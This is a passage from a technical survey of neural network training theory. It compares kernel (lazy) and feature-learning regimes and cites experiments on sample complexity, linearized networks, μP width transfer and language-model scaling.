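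Town and colleagues described how, as the initial scale goes to zero, the network instead stays near a saddle until one neuron grows quickly. That neuron fits every example that activates it and whose label has the same sign as the neuron. The network then stays near the next saddle. In a run with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times their algorithm had predicted without training the network.

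Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels have its sign. If all labels are ±1, the neurons that fit the n₊ positive examples contribute roughly √(n₊/2), √(n₊/4), √(n₊/8) and so on to half the squared norm. These contributions add up to about 2.4√n₊, compared with √n₊ for a single neuron. For such labels, the theorem bounds half the squared norm by at most 5 times its least value, with high probability when n is large and the width is not too large. With 500 examples of each sign, the least value is about 45 and the bound is about 224. The proof does not show how the norm falls as the width increases.

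For other data, the function that even a single ReLU neuron learns can be hard to characterize. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* compares the trained network with the least-norm solution for sufficiently high-dimensional inputs. It finds that a ReLU model selects a subset in a way that depends on the data, which has no counterpart in linear regression.

### A classification test with two relevant coordinates

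Bach and Chizat tested the difference between the norms on clustered data. The first two coordinates of each input fall in one of nine discs of radius 1/8, arranged in a 3 × 3 grid. Each disc receives a random class. The other d − 2 coordinates are uniform noise between −½ and ½.

One experiment compared training both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons to training only its output weights. Test error was averaged over 20 runs, first for different numbers of examples n with the dimension d fixed at 15, then for different d with n fixed at 256. Training both layers gave the lower test error in high dimension. With d = 2, training both layers produced a decision boundary made of straight pieces, while training only the output weights produced a smooth one.

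Their generalization bound points the same way. Let R be the largest length of an input, and let Δ be the distance between the classes after the best projection onto r dimensions. The main term of the bound is a constant times

(R/Δ)^((r+3)/2) / √n,

ignoring an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. For the variation norm, r can be the number of relevant dimensions, here 2, and the exponent is 2.5. For the RKHS norm, the proof gives the bound only with r = d, and the exponent at d = 15 is 9. These are upper bounds, so they do not by themselves prove that the kernel classifier is worse. The experiment supplies that evidence, on data designed to have a hidden low-dimensional structure. It also compares feature learning with training the output weights only, and does not include a lazy network in which all weights train.

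### How many examples each regime needs

Lower bounds for kernel methods sharpen the comparison. In the sparse parity problem, inputs have d coordinates equal to ±1, and the label is the product of k of them. With n examples, a kernel predictor is a linear combination of n functions that do not depend on the labels. The N = d!/(k!(d − k)!) possible products are orthogonal to one another, so the n-dimensional space these functions span can capture, on average over the products, at most a fraction n/N of their variance.

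With d = 100 and k = 4, N is about 3.9 million. A kernel predictor trained on 39,000 examples therefore explains at most 1% of the variance of a typical product, whichever kernel we choose in advance. The limit does not apply to a network that learns which four coordinates matter, because its features depend on the labels.

Takakura and Suzuki (2024), in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, review several such separations. The table leaves out constants.

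| Target | Examples for a network that learns features | Examples for a kernel method | At d = 100, with k = p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of k coordinates | d | d^k | 100 and 10⁸ |
| Certain polynomials of degree p | d² | d^p | 10⁴ and 10⁸ |

The training procedures behind these results differ from ordinary gradient descent. The parity result comes from noisy mean-field training, which can take exponentially long. The polynomial result comes from taking one gradient step on the input weights and then training the output weights. The table shows only the number of examples, not training time. Training can also take long for targets that depend on a single direction, as described in the section on convergence speed.

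Takakura and Suzuki also studied how the kernel changes when the output weights adjust instantly and the input weights follow mean-field Langevin dynamics. The network is then a kernel predictor at every moment, and training the input weights amounts to choosing the kernel. For a target that depends on one direction, the alignment between kernel and target starts at no more than order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and rises to a constant that does not shrink with d. They proved that such networks need fewer examples than any kernel method to learn a class of functions that combines many RKHSs.

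*Regularization Matters* (2018) gives an earlier separation, finding that networks with an explicit weight penalty generalize better on synthetic data than the kernels they induce. Chizat and Bach credit this line of work with a specific example in which the variation-norm classifier improves on the kernel classifier by a factor of d.

At moderate widths, learning features can set in abruptly. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, trained ReLU networks of width 512 on sparse parity with noise and weight decay. With 100 examples, no neuron had picked up the target. With 1,000, a few neurons were strongly aligned with it and most of the others stayed inactive. The infinite-width theory under 1/√m scaling reduces to kernel regression and predicts a gradual improvement. (The "mean field" of the title is an approximation from statistical physics,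 not the 1/m limit.)

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied teacher networks with about as many neurons as input dimensions (d), whose output weights shrink in a regular pattern. They derived heuristically, and checked numerically, that the lowest error any learner can achieve from n examples is of order k_c·d/n, where k_c is the number of teacher neurons that n examples suffice to detect. Each learned direction therefore contributes error of order d/n.

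Extra width could hurt prediction in these experiments. The teacher had 100 neurons in 200 dimensions and produced noisy labels. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher predicted better than one of the same width, because the wider student fitted noise in directions it could not learn. This is consistent with the margin theorems, which concern separable classification and a norm that stays controlled at any width.

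### When a kernel does as well or better

The separations between networks and kernel methods depend on the inputs as well as the target. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) studies targets that depend on only a few input directions. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, kernel methods suffer from the curse of dimensionality. If the inputs vary mostly in the relevant directions, the data are nearly low-dimensional and the kernel methods' disadvantage shrinks. Adding noise to the inputs increases it again. In the paper's experiments, the accuracy of the kernel methods fell rapidly as the noise increased, while the network's accuracy fell less.

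The theoretical advantage also disappears when the target has no hidden structure. If the classes differ in all d dimensions, Bach and Chizat's bound has the same exponent for both norms. The kernel solution is easier to compute because it requires solving only a convex problem with n unknowns. No finite-dimensional convex algorithm is known for the variation-norm classifier, and gradient descent on a wide network has no guaranteed running time for finding it.

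Learning features can even increase the error when the target is constant or smooth along some directions of the input space, as Petrini et al. (2022) showed in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. A network that learns features tends to rely on a few neurons, which makes its function less smooth than the target. They calculated how the error falls with the number of examples and found that methods without feature learning generalize better on such targets, even in high dimension.

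The one-dimensional example shows the same effect. The three points also lie on the smooth curve cos(πx/2), which equals 0.707 at x = ½. The cubic spline gives 0.688 there, an error of 0.02, and the tent gives 0.5, an error of 0.21. If the true function is the tent instead, the spline's error at x = ½ is 0.19.

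## Which regime describes networks trained in practice

In the one-dimensional example, the target determines whether the kernel solution or the least-variation-norm solution predicts better. For networks trained on images and text, we also need to know which solution training approaches. The theorems don't settle this, because ordinary training violates premises of both analyses. A theory may correctly predict that the training loss falls but be wrong about the function the network learns, so each experiment has to test both predictions.

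### How ordinary training departs from the premises

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) points out that a network matches its infinite-width kernel when its width is much larger than the number of training examples. In nearly all networks trained on natural tasks, the width is much smaller than the number of examples. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images, and a typical convolutional network for it has a few hundred channels per layer (a channel plays the role of a neuron). Such networks still have more weights than examples.

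Ordinary training also differs from the theorems in its parametrization, loss and stopping time.

| Ordinary training | Kernel analysis | Mean-field analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard parametrization | applies at very large width, with steps that shrink like 1/m | applies only after rescaling, with μP for deep networks |
| Cross-entropy loss | holds up to a fixed time, or for all time with a penalty or smoothed labels | the flow has no limit on separable data, so the theorem on global optima does not apply |
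| Early stopping | the fixed-time theorem covers it | the fixed-time limit covers it, but the theorem on global optima gives no rate |

A real network can also train with larger steps than its linearized model, because its kernel can change. Under a fixed kernel, one step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ. If ημ = 1.5, the error changes sign and halves. If ημ = 2.5, it changes sign and grows by half. A linearized model diverges once η exceeds the critical rate, which is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which steps somewhat above the critical rate push even a very wide network away from its starting point, into a region of lower curvature.

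According to Lavie and colleagues, modern networks often train near this stability limit. The largest curvature of the loss tends to stay near 2/η, and the loss fluctuates over short periods while falling on average. The proofs that finite mean-field networks stay close to the optimum do not cover this kind of training, because they use the fact that gradient flow never raises the loss.

Large models usually train with Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size and adds momentum. Leaving out momentum, we can write the flow as dθ/dt = −P∇L, where P is a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors. With the square loss, the prediction equation is the same except that the kernel entry for examples i and k becomes ∇f_i · P∇f_k. The new kernel is positive definite whenever the ordinary one is, so in the lazy regime the loss still goes to zero if the scaling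 factors stay above a positive constant.

However, for a fixed P and zero initial output, the linearized model converges to the minimum-norm interpolant for the new kernel, which generally differs from the one that plain gradient descent finds. In practice P also changes during training, so the kernel changes even for a linearized network.

### Language models

The theorems about zero training loss apply least to language models. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, trained GPT-style models with six layers and widths from 192 to 1,536 on 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. A standard transformer of the largest size has roughly 300 million weights, far fewer than the number of tokens, so the smallest eigenvalue of its tangent kernel is zero. The kernel proof doesn't apply because it requires that eigenvalue to be positive.

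The loss on fresh text cannot reach zero in any case, because the same words can continue in many ways. Lavie and colleagues describe the empirical rule that a model with p weights and ample data reaches a loss of about

(p₀/p)^a + L∞,

where p₀, a and the irreducible loss L∞ are constants to fit. A loss that still falls with model size also shows that these models have not reached an infinite-width limit.

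Neither theory guarantees that a language model reaches a global optimum, and nobody can check directly because the lowest attainable loss is unknown. L∞ is only an estimate of it, and Lavie and colleagues warn that the form of the scaling law may be an artefact of how people fit it. Both theories leave the steady fall of these models' loss largely unexplained.

### Forcing networks into the lazy regime

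In the paper that introduced the κ criterion, Chizat and colleagues also tested whether laziness helps or hurts. They trained a 50-neuron ReLU student on 1,000 examples from a three-neuron teacher in 100 dimensions. As they increased the scale of the initial weights, the test loss rose until it plateaued at the linearized model's test loss. They also recorded the best test loss during training to check that a lack of early stopping did not explain the result.

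Under 1/√m scaling, where m is the width, wider student networks became lazy and generalized poorly, whereas under 1/m scaling the test loss stayed close to zero for large m.

For a more realistic test, they trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They subtracted its initial output, multiplied the result by a factor α between 1 and 10 million, and divided the square loss by α². As α grew, test accuracy dropped considerably and then levelled off. The share of ReLU neurons that responded to the same inputs before and after training rose, as expected in the lazy regime.

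Finally, they tried to make the linearized networks as good as possible by widening VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18, a residual network, sevenfold.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

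Two earlier linear methods with simpler, untrained features reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the same test set, outperforming the linearized networks.

The training accuracies matter as much as the test accuracies. A linear model with far more weights than examples should be able to fit all the training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute the failure to fit it to poor conditioning, where the kernel's eigenvalues differ so much in size that some errors take extremely long to disappear. Laziness therefore slowed convergence even though it made convergence easier to prove, and the table's accuracies partly reflect unfinished training. The paper mentions a linearized convolutional network that avoided the conditioning problem through a specially designed architecture and reached 77.4%.

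### Finite networks and their infinite-width kernels

Lee and colleagues avoided slow optimization by solving the infinite-width kernel problem exactly. They compared the result with finite networks on CIFAR-10, using the square loss. The comparison covered three architectures: a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons, and two convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels. Only one of the convolutional networks averages its final features over all image positions (pooling).

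The base networks were trained with learning rates below the critical value and without weight decay. Each ensemble averaged the outputs of 64 such networks with different random initializations. The table gives test accuracies for networks with 1/√width factors in every layer, as in the kernel analysis.

| Architecture | One network, small steps | Ensemble | Infinite-width tangent kernel | Kernel with image preprocessing and augmentation | Network with augmentation, weight decay, large steps and early stopping |
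|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | about 58% | 58.3% | 61.5% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | about 71% | 66.8% | 70.5% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | about 85% | 77.0% | 83.7% | 86.7% |

In the fully connected row, a single network does much worse than the kernel, but averaging the predictions of an ensemble removes the random part that comes from the initial weights, and the ensemble matches the kernel. At least as measured by accuracy, the kernel theory describes the average trained function quite well with small steps and a width of 2,048.

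With pooling, even a single network beats the kernel. Larger steps added one to two points for the fully connected and pooling networks. Combining weight decay with early stopping added 10 to 15 points for the convolutional network without pooling. Weight decay takes a network out of the kernel regime even at large width, because it pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty that corresponds to kernel regression pulls them towards their initial values.

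Lee and colleagues also found that the tangent kernel usually did no better than the simpler kernel that describes training only the output weights, so lazy training of the lower layers usually gave no benefit in their experiments. In the pooling network, the output-weight kernel reached 78.0% accuracy, one percentage point more than the tangent kernel.

Without data augmentation, every finite network could fit the training data except the linearized pooling network, whose training accuracy stayed below 90% after more than 10 million steps. Its conditioning was worse by a factor of 1,024, the number of pixels in an image. At around 10,000 examples, rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic also began to obscure the smallest eigenvalues of the pooling kernels. The kernel proof requires the smallest eigenvalue to be positive, but that eigenvalue can be so small that the proof doesn't guarantee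 a fit in any realistic training time.

The step size can also change which architecture performs best. *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports that with sufficiently small steps, the test error of a wide network approaches that of its tangent kernel. In one experiment, a network with seven hidden layers did better than one with a single hidden layer when the steps were small. The shallow network did better when each used its own best step size, so comparing their tangent kernels would have ranked the tuned networks in the wrong order.

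### How far the tangent kernel moves

We can also measure the kernel directly during training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) did this in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* for ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They defined the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores changes in overall size. To estimate how fast the kernel changes, they compared kernels 0.4 epochs apart (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

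The kernel changed very quickly during the first two to three epochs and then kept changing at a low, constant speed, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

They then tested when the kernel becomes good enough to complete training. They trained the full network for some number of epochs, linearized it at the weights it had reached, and continued with the linear model. Linearizing after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from linearizing at initialization. Linearizing after 30 to 90 epochs matched the result of training the full network for all 200 epochs.

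A very small step size did not remove the gap in the first few epochs, so large steps alone cannot explain it. The kernel at initialization therefore predicts the final function badly, but the kernel from partway through training predicts it well.

Vyas and colleagues measured how quickly test error falls as the number of training examples n grows. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer on images of dogs and horses from a large synthetic extension of CIFAR-10. They chose the kernel parametrization to guarantee that the network would approach its kernel at infinite width. The test error fell roughly as n^(−β).

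| Predictor | Exponent β | Fall in error for 1,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 8.3-fold |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 4.4-fold |
| Tangent kernel of the finite network at initialization | 0.185 | 3.6-fold |

The network's exponent β stayed higher than the infinite-width kernel's when the training procedure changed. It was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher, 0.262 with one ten times lower and 0.294 with full-batch gradient descent. Without early stopping it was 0.292, compared with 0.219 for the kernel. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so the network with 1,024 channels was still far from the kernel limit.

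With 4,000 examples, widening the network first reduced its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The increase was larger on images of house numbers, with 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels. Under this parametrization, the infinite-width limit thus predicts worse than the networks it is meant to explain. Vyas and colleagues claim only that such settings exist, and both of their main tasks have just two classes.

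Vyas and colleagues describe the early phase differently from Fort and colleagues. They extracted the kernel at many points during training, fitted it to all 64,000 training examples and plotted its test error on logarithmic axes. The error hardly changed for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, when the network and its linearization behaved almost identically. It then fell at a steady rate on those axes until the network had nearly fitted its training data. They note that the two sets of measurements are compatible, because a steady decline on logarithmic axes looks like a fast start followed by a slow phase on ordinary ones.

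In their experiments, fitting a trained network's final kernel to the network's own training examples recovered its accuracy. But when they extracted kernels after training on 16,000 and 64,000 examples and kept them fixed, the exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097. A network's kernel keeps improving as the data grow, and a theory of the learned function has to predict this improvement.

### Networks of different widths under μP

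The mean-field analysis and μP predict that features change at any width, and that sufficiently wide networks change in the same way. Lauditi and colleagues tested these predictions in residual networks under μP on CIFAR-10, with widths from 256 to 2,048. They tracked the singular values of a hidden weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. At initialization, the matrix is random and its singular values fill a predictable band.

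During training, a few singular values left the band and grew, while the band stayed in place. These large values correspond to directions the network has learned. They changed in nearly the same way at every width, and even the networks of width 256 behaved much like those of width 2,048.

If networks of different widths train in the same way, engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one. Adam changes how the learning rate should scale, because it divides out the size of the gradient and so moves each weight by about η per step at any width. The learning rate for hidden weights must therefore be inversely proportional to width to keep the combined effect of their updates on the next layer constant. For a model eight times wider, Lavie and colleagues' recipe divides the hidden learning rate, the hidden initial variance and the output multiplier by eight,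 and keeps the learning rates of the first and last layers the same.

Lavie and colleagues report that a width of about 500 is often enough for this transfer to work, and that larger models consistently perform better under μP. They also note that the small model has to train on the same data set as the large one, which usually means far more data than suits its size, and that the transferred settings are not always the best ones. Layer-specific learning rates can also make transfer work in the standard parametrization, so successful transfer is not unique to μP.

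### The richness parameter

Changing a single parameter, γ, can move a network between the two regimes at any width. Lauditi and colleagues scale the output by 1/(γm) and multiply the learning rate by γ²m. By the earlier estimate of neuron movement, each neuron then moves a distance of about γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the mean-field scaling, and γ near zero gives lazy training. The kernel scaling corresponds to γ = 1/√m, so widening a network under that scaling also makes its training lazier.

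Lauditi and colleagues confirmed the pattern in deep linear networks whose width was comparable to the input dimension and the number of examples. A larger γ pushed the learned singular values further from the random band. The largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, which limits the usable learning rate, grew during training in almost the same way at every width under μP, but its growth depended strongly on width under the kernel parametrization.

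The theory that predicts these curves for nonlinear networks assumes a fixed number of training steps while the width goes to infinity. Lauditi and colleagues say this limit overestimates performance when the dataset is large compared with the model. It also doesn't describe the weights of larger models. In a residual network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, training deformed the whole band of singular values. The deformation was stronger in GPT-style models, which choose among about 50,000 tokens, many more than their width. To explain this, Lauditi and colleagues analyzed a linear network with as many outputs as neurons, but only for one step of gradient descent.

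### What linearized models still describe

Simon and colleagues argue that the kernel limit is the wrong infinite-width limit to study, because hidden activations do not change during training. In feature-learning limits, groups of neurons specialize, and the network learns the relevant directions of high-dimensional data. The measurements of kernel movement and the consistency of μP networks both support this view of the learned function. These experiments provide much less evidence about convergence, since none tests whether training reaches a global optimum at infinite width.

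There is also more than one feature-learning limit. Simon and colleagues report that very deep residual networks have two, with blocks scaled by 1/depth or by 1/√depth, and that these lead realistic transformers to qualitatively different solutions. They consider it unclear which limit matters more. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, identify the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier beyond the idealized limits.

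The case for the kernel theory rests on its predictions. Simon and colleagues note that, for a linearized network and the square loss, the theory accurately predicts the expected test error for any target from the structure of the inputs. It also reproduces scaling laws and the way test error can fall, rise and fall again as a model grows. Measurements by Vyas and colleagues show that the theory's exponents can be too pessimistic, but the exponents still give a baseline for measuring the benefit of learned features.

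The baseline is slow to compute for large data sets. With n training examples, computing the kernel takes time proportional to n² and solving for the predictor takes time proportional to n³, so ten times as much data makes these steps take 100 and 1,000 times as long. For the pooling network on all of CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU-hours.

A kernel at initialization can also indicate how hard a task will be. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) measured how well targets align with the kernel, meaning how much of each target lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Across a diverse set of tasks, the full network generally learned better-aligned targets more easily. A kernel can rank tasks well by difficulty even when it predicts the wrong error for each one.

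Linearization may be most accurate when training starts from a model that has already learned its features. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which adjusts pretrained weights on new data, takes place close to the linear regime. The κ criterion suggests that this is because a pretrained model's outputs may already be near their targets, so the weights need to move only a little. The kernel at the starting point also already contains features from pretraining. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that linearizing partway through training loses almost nothing. A task that requires substantially new features would need larger updates, and the theory would then not guarantee that the linear approximation stays accurate.
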